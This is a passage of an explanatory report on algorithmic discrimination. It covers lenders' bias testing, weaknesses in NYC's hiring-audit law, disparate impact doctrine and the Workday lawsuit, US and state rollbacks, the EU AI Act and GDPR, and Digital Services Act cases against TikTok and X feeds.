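Everyone interviewed at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated team. The team usually starts by sorting models by risk, and it gives the most scrutiny to those that approve or price loans. It then reviews the models' inputs. Some firms keep green, yellow and red lists, where green inputs are clearly connected to creditworthiness, yellow ones need more analysis and red ones are banned. The riskiest models also get a disparate impact test. If the test reveals a problem, many teams search for a less discriminatory model.

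Firms differ greatly in how well they search for fairer models. Most interviewees relied mainly on drop-one analysis, which tests the effect of removing one input at a time. One engineer called it "an old school method" that no longer works. Modern models can often reconstruct a missing input from the others. A few firms built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

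Executives make the final decision, and many refuse to give up any model performance to reduce bias. One interviewee complained of colleagues who treated a change of 0.000001 in a model's accuracy score as meaningful. Others pointed out that the same firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% through ordinary ageing before they retrain it. If a bank accepts that loss for convenience, it is hard to see why it would not accept the same loss to reduce a racial gap.

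Many lenders fear disparate treatment claims, so they do not let the people who build a model see data on race, or even the results of the bias test. A separate team runs the test and tells the builders to change the model, but cannot tell them what was wrong. One bank gave its builders an automatic tool that estimates bias without showing them anyone's race. It limited how often they could use the tool, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out the hidden information.

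Several interviewees said much of the work is preparing documents to justify a disparity to regulators. One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical tests for models that used ordinary credit data, partly because it was not sure what it would change.

Interviewees said lenders test mainly because regulators regularly examine them, and less because of private lawsuits. "They do it because they're afraid of regulation," one said. Lawsuits seem to matter too. *Enforcing Fair Lending* (Maury, Suher and Zhang, 2026) studied US legal actions from 1991 to 2023 and found that lenders rejected significantly fewer Black applicants after settling claims of discrimination against Black borrowers. Other banks in the same cities also changed their decisions. These findings are compatible, because examinations can keep a compliance team busy every year while a settlement changes a particular bank's lending.

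The interviews exclude small lenders, and people who do this work may describe it too favorably. The interviews also took place before federal regulators retreated from disparate impact, so testing may have declined since then.

### How to pass without being fair

An organisation that chooses its own bias test has a good chance of passing it, and the simplest way to do so is to choose a convenient measure. One lender in the study by Black and colleagues compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate. It considered a model low-risk if the gap had not grown, so a model that reproduced every existing disparity would pass.

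The rules can also prescribe an unhelpful measure. For tools that give scores, New York City's law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 100 white and 100 Black applicants take a test and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio (one group's rate divided by the other's) is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 white applicants and five Black applicants, the ratio for interviews, the outcome that matters to applicants, is 0.33.

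Auditors also choose which thresholds to apply. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, propose nine measures for software that ranks job applicants in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026). Their reports show each result against a strict research threshold and a relaxed one for executive and legal readers. Labelling the relaxed threshold openly is better than hiding it, but a manager who wants the software to pass can still rely on the more lenient result.

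Researchers tested the audit method on artificial résumés for 100 base candidates. They found no problem in how scores changed or who stayed on the shortlist, but got borderline results for movement within the ranking and for ranking quality. One borderline result came from the neutral résumés, which contained no added sign of any group, so such a result is not always evidence of bias. Using several measures makes it harder to miss a problem, but it also makes it easier for a company to publish only the favourable results, unless it commits in advance to publishing all of them.

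A model that passes an audit honestly can also fail a later one. *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that the people a system judges almost never come from the same population as its training data. Suppose a hiring model recommends 50% of white applicants, 70% of Black applicants with work experience and 30% of Black graduates without it. If the audit data contain equal numbers of the two Black groups, the model recommends 50% of Black applicants overall and passes. If the company then recruits at universities and graduates become 80% of its Black applicants, their overall rate falls to 38% and the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate falls to 0.76, even though the model has not changed. Changing the cut-off, retraining the model or using it for a new job can also lower the ratio. Changes like these may explain why some pymetrics models showed adverse impact despite the company's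 checks. The only real protection is to repeat the audit on recent decisions.

### New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Local Law 144 has three main requirements for employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion:

- An independent auditor must test the tool every year.
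- The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website.
- The employer must notify candidates that it uses the tool and tell them how to request an alternative, though it does not always have to provide one.

The audit must give selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and it does not have to cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other discrimination laws still apply.

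The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

Wright and colleagues tested compliance a few months after the law took effect. They had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

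The study cannot show how many of the 95% of employers without an audit were breaking the law. An employer without one might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool falls outside the definition, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample consisted largely of employers that recruit Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

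Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but there is reason to suspect that employers withheld bad results. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Employers have an incentive to withhold low ratios because these could help someone sue for discrimination, while the fine for not posting is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

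Gerchick and colleagues later found worse results in their larger collection, where 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because each audit contains many ratios, some based on very few people, and one low ratio may be due to chance. The law does not require a significance test, which would help readers judge whether it is.

The audits' data were often a bigger problem than their results. The law lets an employer rely on data pooled from other employers that use the same tool, so its audit may include little or no data on its own applicants. About 16% of audit reports used "test data" instead of real applications. In at least one, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which produces roughly equal results for every group, whatever the real tool does. The law also requires a new audit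 every year, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023.

Enforcement was weak as well. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. The staff also found at least 17 potential problems in 32 published audits in which the department had found only one.

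The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, DLA Piper reports, and promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the tools. It now has a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to head consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. He has emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The department also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities.

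Better enforcement could expose employers that wrongly claim the law does not cover them, but it would do less about audits that follow the rules and still reveal little. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future audit laws require employers to send every audit to a public archive in a standard format and to keep old audits available. Lending regulators can inspect a company's models without waiting for a complaint, and a similar power over hiring systems would help more.

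## Laws on discrimination by automated decisions

When software unfairly rejects someone for a job or a loan, that person must mostly rely on laws written for human decision-makers. The US federal government has been trying since 2025 to get rid of the most useful of these laws. The European Union has written new rules for automated decisions but has postponed the main ones.

### How a disparate impact claim works

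The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company could not show that they were closely related to job performance. The Court ruled against the company regardless of its intentions. In 1991, Congress added the doctrine to Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts.

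A claim under Title VII has three steps:

1. The applicant identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparity.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by proposing a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

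Suppose a call centre uses software that recommends 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 350 of 1,000 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.70 and the z-score is about 6.8, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. A rejected Black applicant who can obtain these figures has probably completed the first step of a disparate impact claim.

To justify the software, the call centre could check whether the people it hired with high scores later resolved more customers' problems than those it hired with low scores. If they did, the call centre has a good defence. It may have no such evidence if the model only learned to recognise people who resemble current staff.

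Suppose the defence succeeds, but the applicant's expert then retrains the model without one input, the length of gaps between jobs. The new model predicts performance equally well and recommends 480 white and 430 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. If the call centre refuses to switch to it, it loses the case. Lenders that search for less discriminatory models are preparing for this third step.

Older applicants have a weaker claim under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, because an employer can defend a disparity by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than business necessity.

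### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of how this law applies to hiring software began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and was rejected every time, once in less than an hour. His lawyers say his résumé could have revealed his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, according to Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

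Workday was not the employer in any of these cases. But Title VII's definition of an employer includes the employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that a vendor can be an agent. She reasoned that Workday's customers had allegedly delegated a traditional part of hiring to it, namely rejecting applicants. In a passage quoted by Epstein Becker Green, she described the software, as alleged, as "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth". By this logic, a company that sells spreadsheets would not become an agent just because a recruiter used one to sort applicants. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reported.

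Without the agent theory, someone rejected by 100 employers might have to file 100 lawsuits, each against a company that may know little about how its software works.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people aged 40 or over can choose to join. She found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The decision was preliminary and applied a low legal standard, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

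Workday then argued that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, HR Dive reported. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have taken Workday's view in other cases, so an appeal could end this part of the lawsuit.

On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. She held that the Act can apply to applicants who live outside California because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its headquarters in the state. She also held that under the Act Workday is responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she allowed a disability claim based on proxies for illness, such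 as medical leave. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer, but only because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Its arguments, as set out in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), include these:

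- The lawsuit challenges three features, built by two companies on different data, which each customer switches on and configures for itself.
- There is no evidence that the software scored the overwhelming majority of the people in the age collective.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over does not include it.
- Applicants reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that used a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that did not.

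The last argument is weaker than it sounds. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Most applicants would therefore report rejection or silence with or without screening software. Testing whether a feature made a difference would require comparing rejection rates for similar applicants. The missing age data is a more serious problem, because nobody can calculate an impact ratio for older applicants without knowing which applicants are older.

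Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and decide whether applicants can sue together, not whether the software discriminates. The main precedent, *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), favours Workday. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together because thousands of managers had made pay and promotion decisions at their own discretion. The plaintiffs therefore need to show that Workday's software is a single practice, while Workday argues that it is thousands of different ones.

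### Whether existing law suits algorithms

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that disparate impact law is better suited to algorithms than to human decision-makers. Many other legal scholars think it is poorly suited to algorithms.

The argument is that each of the three steps of a discrimination claim is easier for an applicant when the decision came from a model rather than a manager. First, a model applies the same criteria to everyone, so an expert can run it on a large group of applicants and compare the results by race. A disparity in human decisions is hard to trace to any one practice, because a manager may judge the same résumé differently when tired. Second, the employer has to explain why it needs the model's particular inputs and weights, whereas it can defend a manager's "holistic judgment" in vague terms. Third, the applicant's expert can remove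 an input from the model, retrain it and measure the difference, which she cannot do with a manager's thinking.

Kim and Eisler also argue that disparate impact law can apply to a model too complex for anyone to understand, because the law is based on outcomes and so doesn't require courts to know how a model, or a manager, reached a decision. They think an opaque model hurts the employer, because the employer will struggle to prove that a model it cannot explain is necessary.

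This argument is largely convincing for the first and third steps. On the second, Kim and Eisler probably overstate the employer's difficulty, because a company can show that scores predict job performance without knowing how the model produces them. They also treat an algorithm as a single practice, but Pymetrics used 555 models, and results for one may not apply to another. Workday is making much the same argument in court.

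If the law suits algorithms so well, there should be more successful lawsuits. Kim and Eisler blame a lack of information. Applicants often do not know that software assessed them, and those who do know see only their own result. Kim and Eisler propose three remedies:

- **Testers:** people could send invented applications to automated systems and sue over the results. The Supreme Court has allowed testers to sue in housing cases since 1982.
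- **Reporting:** employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms would have to report outcomes by protected group.
- **Audit rights:** regulators could demand a system's overall results without its source code.

Testers would be better at detecting a direct reaction to race than a disparate impact. The other two remedies would produce the right data but require new legal duties. Kim and Eisler's claim that existing law is enough therefore applies only to the test for discrimination itself.

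Kim and Eisler's model for reporting is the federal EEO-1 report, in which large employers list their workers by race, ethnicity, sex and type of job. But the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish this and similar reports, and its commissioners voted 2–1 on 8 December to end the requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

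### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281 to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and review those already under way, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn. A president cannot repeal a statute, so the order's effect varies by area of law.

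| Area | Federal change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Justice Department opinion of June 2026 against the EEOC's guidelines | Title VII itself, which applicants can still use in court |
| Credit | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule, in effect since 21 July 2026 | The ban on disparate treatment, and state laws |
| Federally funded programmes | Justice Department rule of December 2025 and Transportation Department rule of June 2026 | The ban on intentional discrimination |

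The change to federally funded programmes leaves the least protection. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2001, only agencies have been able to enforce the disparate impact rules they made under Title VI, so when an agency deletes its rules, nobody can bring a disparate impact claim based on them. The Department of Justice (2025) made the change without first asking for public comment. It said the change reflected the law's original meaning, avoided constitutional concerns and reduced compliance costs. The Department of Transportation (2026) gave similar reasons.

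The credit rule ends an approach that regulators had followed for nearly 50 years, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. The CFPB concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not authorize disparate-impact liability", as quoted by the consulting firm KPMG. The rule also restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents borrowers' interests, says that a lawsuit in Washington, DC, seeks to overturn the rule. Even if the rule survives, banks cannot simply stop testing for disparate impact, because states such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey still have strict laws. Many will probably test less, though, since they have less to fear from federal examiners.

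The Justice Department wants to change what each side must prove in employment cases. Under its opinion, an employer needs to show only that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The applicant must show that the practice directly caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative. The call centre in the earlier example had never checked whether its software predicted performance, so it would probably lose at the second step under the usual reading of Title VII. Under the department's reading, it could win if the applicant's expert failed to build a better model.

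Crowell & Moring warns in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that employers can still lose disparate impact cases despite the opinion. The firm expects employers to use the department's arguments in court. Kim and Eisler point out that a later administration could reverse the opinion.

The best argument for the retreat from disparate impact law is that the law can encourage the discrimination it is meant to prevent. An employer worried about its impact ratio can easily raise it by favouring applicants of one race. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination. Justice Antonin Scalia questioned in that case whether disparate impact law was compatible with the constitutional guarantee of equal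 protection.

Defenders of the disparate-impact doctrine reply that a disparity does not by itself make a practice illegal, since an employer with a good reason for the practice can keep it. They also say the doctrine helps catch people who hide deliberate discrimination, a purpose the US Supreme Court endorsed in a 2015 housing case. Without the doctrine, a company could use an unnecessary rule that excludes mostly Black applicants and avoid liability as long as nobody could prove that it meant to discriminate.

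The worry about quotas is reasonable for employers who would rather adjust their numbers than pay for a trial, but it applies less to software. In the call centre example, the expert narrowed the disparity by removing an input about employment gaps, and the new model judged every applicant by the same standard without using race. Intent is also especially hard to prove when a model has learned a discriminatory pattern by itself, so a law that covered only intentional discrimination would miss most causes of algorithmic bias.

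### State laws

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024. It would have required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including by managing risks and carrying out impact assessments. Businesses called it too complex, and Governor Jared Polis, who signed it, asked for changes. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, and the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement. Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, before the original had taken effect.

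Colorado's new law applies from 1 January 2027 to software that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, loans, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. An employer that uses software to rank applicants must tell them so in advance. If it rejects an applicant, it must explain the decision and the software's part in it within 30 days. The applicant can then ask the employer to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a person reconsider the application, "to the extent commercially reasonable" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

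The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the software and may not simply defer to it. The requirement is sensible because people in one experiment followed biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. But it will be hard to enforce, because a reviewer who agrees with the software in 95% of cases may be deferring to it or may be looking at good recommendations.

The replacement also drops the duty to look for discrimination across groups. Rejected applicants will learn more about their own cases, but nobody has to calculate whether the software rejects more women than men. The notices could still help with the first of Kim and Eisler's information problems, because applicants will know which decisions involved software.

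Illinois and California have instead applied their existing civil rights laws to automated decisions.

| Law | Main requirement | Covers unequal outcomes between groups? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 (repealed) | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Attorney general |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Notice, explanation, correction and human review | No, but the state's other discrimination laws still apply | Attorney general |
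| Illinois, from January 2026 | No use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment; notice to workers and applicants | Yes | State agency and individuals |
| California civil rights rules, from October 2025 | No discrimination through automated systems in employment; four years of records | Yes | State agency and individuals |

Illinois also forbids employers to use postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. California's rules do not require bias tests, but a court may consider whether an employer ran any, how good they were and what it did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test but, unlike New York City's Local Law 144, does not prescribe a particular measure. From January 2027, separate rules from California's privacy regulator require many businesses to give notice, and in some cases an opt-out, when technology replaces or largely replaces human judgement in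 important decisions.

Colorado's new law gives companies more chances to avoid a penalty. Individuals cannot sue under it, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. The law does settle how vendors and employers share liability, a question the Workday case raises. When someone sues under Colorado's discrimination laws over an automated decision, a court will divide liability between the vendor and the employer according to fault, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

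The federal government has also tried to restrict state AI laws in general. A budget bill included a proposed moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's original law, claiming that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results. An executive order cannot cancel a state law. That requires an act of Congress or a court ruling. Laws like Illinois's would be harder to challenge than Colorado's original, at least in employment, because Title VII expressly allows states to ban discrimination themselves.

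### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems before anyone has shown that they caused harm. It classifies systems as high-risk if they are used for certain purposes, such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

A company that sells a résumé screener in the EU would have to meet most of its obligations before putting it on the market. It would have to assess the risks to people's rights, examine the training data for likely biases and take steps to correct them. It would also have to document how the system works, test its accuracy, and design it to keep logs and let a person oversee and overrule it. For most uses of this kind, the company would check its own compliance and then register the system in an EU database.

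An employer using the screener would have to follow its instructions, assign trained people to supervise it and tell applicants about it. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance, would also have to assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Anyone significantly affected by a decision would have a right to an explanation of the system's role in it. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

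The Act requires providers to look for bias and reduce it, but it sets no maximum disparity like the one in the four-fifths rule. This avoids rewarding companies for passing one convenient test, but it leaves much of the decision about how much disparity is acceptable to technical standards and regulators' judgement.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, those that are not part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The delay has a practical justification, because the technical standards that companies need were late. But it also gives companies another 16 months to introduce systems under the old rules, and the Act generally covers a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly.

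The amendment also made it easier to test for bias. EU data protection law treats data on race and health, though not sex or age, as especially sensitive and usually forbids companies to process it, so a developer might be unable to check whether its system disadvantaged Black applicants. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if they had no other way, and required them to protect the data and delete it afterwards. The amendment extended this permission beyond those providers. Privacy advocates have reason to be wary, since the Dutch tax authority's records of nationality show the harm that can result when an agency holds such data for other purposes, but companies cannot measure differences between groups without knowing who belongs to each.

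Discrimination is already illegal in the EU, regardless of when the AI Act's rules take effect. European laws on indirect discrimination resemble the American doctrine of disparate impact. Once someone presents facts suggesting that a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, the employer has to prove that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary.

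### Solely automated decisions

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let people ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

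Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a gap. A bank could have an employee click "confirm" on 200 automated refusals a day and say that a person had decided each one. European regulators do not accept such token involvement, but a decision falls outside Article 22 if an employee really considers each case, even if the software's score usually determines the outcome. Colorado's new law is broader in this respect, because it covers decisions that software materially influences.

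The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A vendor can therefore be responsible under Article 22 even when its customer formally makes the decision, much as Judge Lin held that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent.

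In February 2025 the Court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a system used their data to reach a particular result, and that a complicated formula is not enough. A woman refused a phone contract might learn from such an explanation that her address lowered her score. She would still need data about other people to find out whether the same system refuses migrants more often, and Article 22 does not give her access to that data.

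## Laws on recommender systems

The laws on automated decisions barely apply to feeds, because the choice of which post to show someone rarely has a legal or similarly significant effect on that person. The EU regulates feeds mainly through the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. The United States has no comparable federal law, and the First Amendment's protection of free speech rules out many of the measures a legislature might want to take against hostile feeds.

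### The duties in the Digital Services Act

Article 27 applies to nearly all online platforms. A platform must explain in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of its recommender system and why some matter more than others. It does not have to publish the weights. X could probably comply by writing that it considers how likely a user is to reply to a post, without revealing how much more a reply counts than a like.

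Knowing the parameters also doesn't tell a user what the platform is trying to achieve, because the same visible design can serve several objectives. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) lists fifteen that can lead a platform to depart from independent advice, including keeping users engaged, creating space for adverts and exerting ideological influence.

The other duties relevant to feeds apply only to services with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services and is mainly responsible for supervising them. Its list gives YouTube 416.6 million monthly users, TikTok 135.9 million and X 115.1 million. The Commission added Reddit in August 2026. The duties start four months after designation, so they will not apply to Reddit until about the end of December.

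Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one version that is not based on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a user's personal data. This version need not be the default or chronological. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide, so other people's engagement still determines much of what the user sees.

In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram easy for Dutch users to choose, and to stop the apps from automatically switching back to the profiled ones. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, brought the case, and Meta appealed. The case is unusual because the European Commission normally enforces these duties under the Digital Services Act. The law professor Peers (2026) notes that the case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can also enforce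 the Act in court.

Articles 34 and 35 may be the most powerful. A very large platform must assess the "systemic risks" created by its service, including its algorithms, every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact. The categories Peers lists include illegal content, harm to human rights, harm to minors and well-being, and "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Non-discrimination is among the rights covered, so a platform whose software shows job adverts mostly to men would have to consider that effect. The articles do not mention affective polarisation, but it could count as a risk to civic discourse.

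The platform must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. These measures can include testing and changing its ranking. An independent auditor checks its compliance every year.

Article 40 lets approved researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks. They apply through a national regulator, under a procedure that opened in October 2025. Platforms must also give qualifying researchers access to data already public on the service, such as posts and view counts, so they do not have to collect it page by page.

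### Fines and preliminary findings

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. By 6 November 2026 it had listed three fines: €120 million for X, €200 million for the online marketplace Temu and €550 million for another marketplace, AliExpress. None was for how a social network ranks posts.

In December 2025, X received the first fine under the Act, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026). The fine was for breaching transparency rules, including by obstructing researchers' access to public data. The EU accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The Commission had also accused TikTok and Meta in October 2025 of breaching their duty to give researchers access to data.

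Those accusations were preliminary findings, in which the Commission sets out its case. The company can then inspect the evidence and reply. The case can end in a fine, binding promises by the company, or no decision against it.

In 2026 the Commission began issuing preliminary findings against the design of feeds. In February it objected to features of TikTok such as infinite scroll, which it said could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this account "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the Commission made a similar accusation about Instagram and Facebook (Law360, *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*).

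### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

On 6 November 2026 the Commission went further and challenged the ranking itself. It preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed creates "rabbit holes", because the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials believed this was the first enforcement action of its kind in the world.

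The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns mental health, not political polarisation, and gives sadness, isolation and body image as examples of the content involved. Investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. A single video about what someone eats in a day may be harmless, but officials argued that hundreds in a row could harm a vulnerable teenager.

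The investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They concluded that TikTok's safeguards do not work:

- "Dispersion", TikTok's method of mixing other topics into a repetitive feed, was ineffective.
- Refreshing the feed helped only briefly.
- The "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

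The Commission wants TikTok to rely less on how long people watch and more on what they say they want, according to EUalive's *EU accuses TikTok of pushing users into harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reported that TikTok rejected the Commission's findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, but this also prevents outside researchers from judging how strong the evidence is.

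The same reasoning could in principle apply to politics. A feed might show someone hundreds of legal posts that mock the other party, none of them very harmful alone. But the Commission would have to show that the repetition damages civic discourse, and the experiments on hostile posts have found only small effects on people's feelings.

Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired a provision in the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. The provision would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children.

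### Elections on TikTok and ranking on X

The two cases most relevant to polarisation have moved much more slowly. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election, which the independent candidate Călin Georgescu had won. Romanian authorities had given the Commission intelligence documents about large disinformation campaigns on TikTok, allegedly amplified by networks of automated accounts.

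The Commission opened proceedings that month into TikTok's policies on political adverts and the risk that organised groups could manipulate its recommender system, according to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024). The Commission is also examining whether TikTok dealt properly with the regional and linguistic aspects of national elections, according to The Diplomat Bucharest's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024). TikTok says it removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians in 2024.

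In January 2026, two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the Commission's response "unacceptably slow", according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). The investigation was still open in October. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission was requesting a large amount of evidence from TikTok and could also learn from other European elections, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). None of the preliminary findings against TikTok so far concerns elections.

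One difficulty is deciding what would count as a breach. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* describes a test by Global Witness in which TikTok's feed strongly favoured Georgescu over his rival Elena Lasconi. Either fake accounts or real voters who enjoyed his videos could have caused this. It is reasonable to expect a platform to resist fake accounts, but far less clear that it should correct for a candidate's popularity.

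The European Commission has been investigating X's recommender system since December 2023 and extended the investigation in January 2026 (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to IT-Online, the case now covers all systemic risks from X's ranking, including the effect of switching to a system based on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. By 6 November 2026, the Commission had listed no finding on the ranking.

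### What platforms say about their own risks

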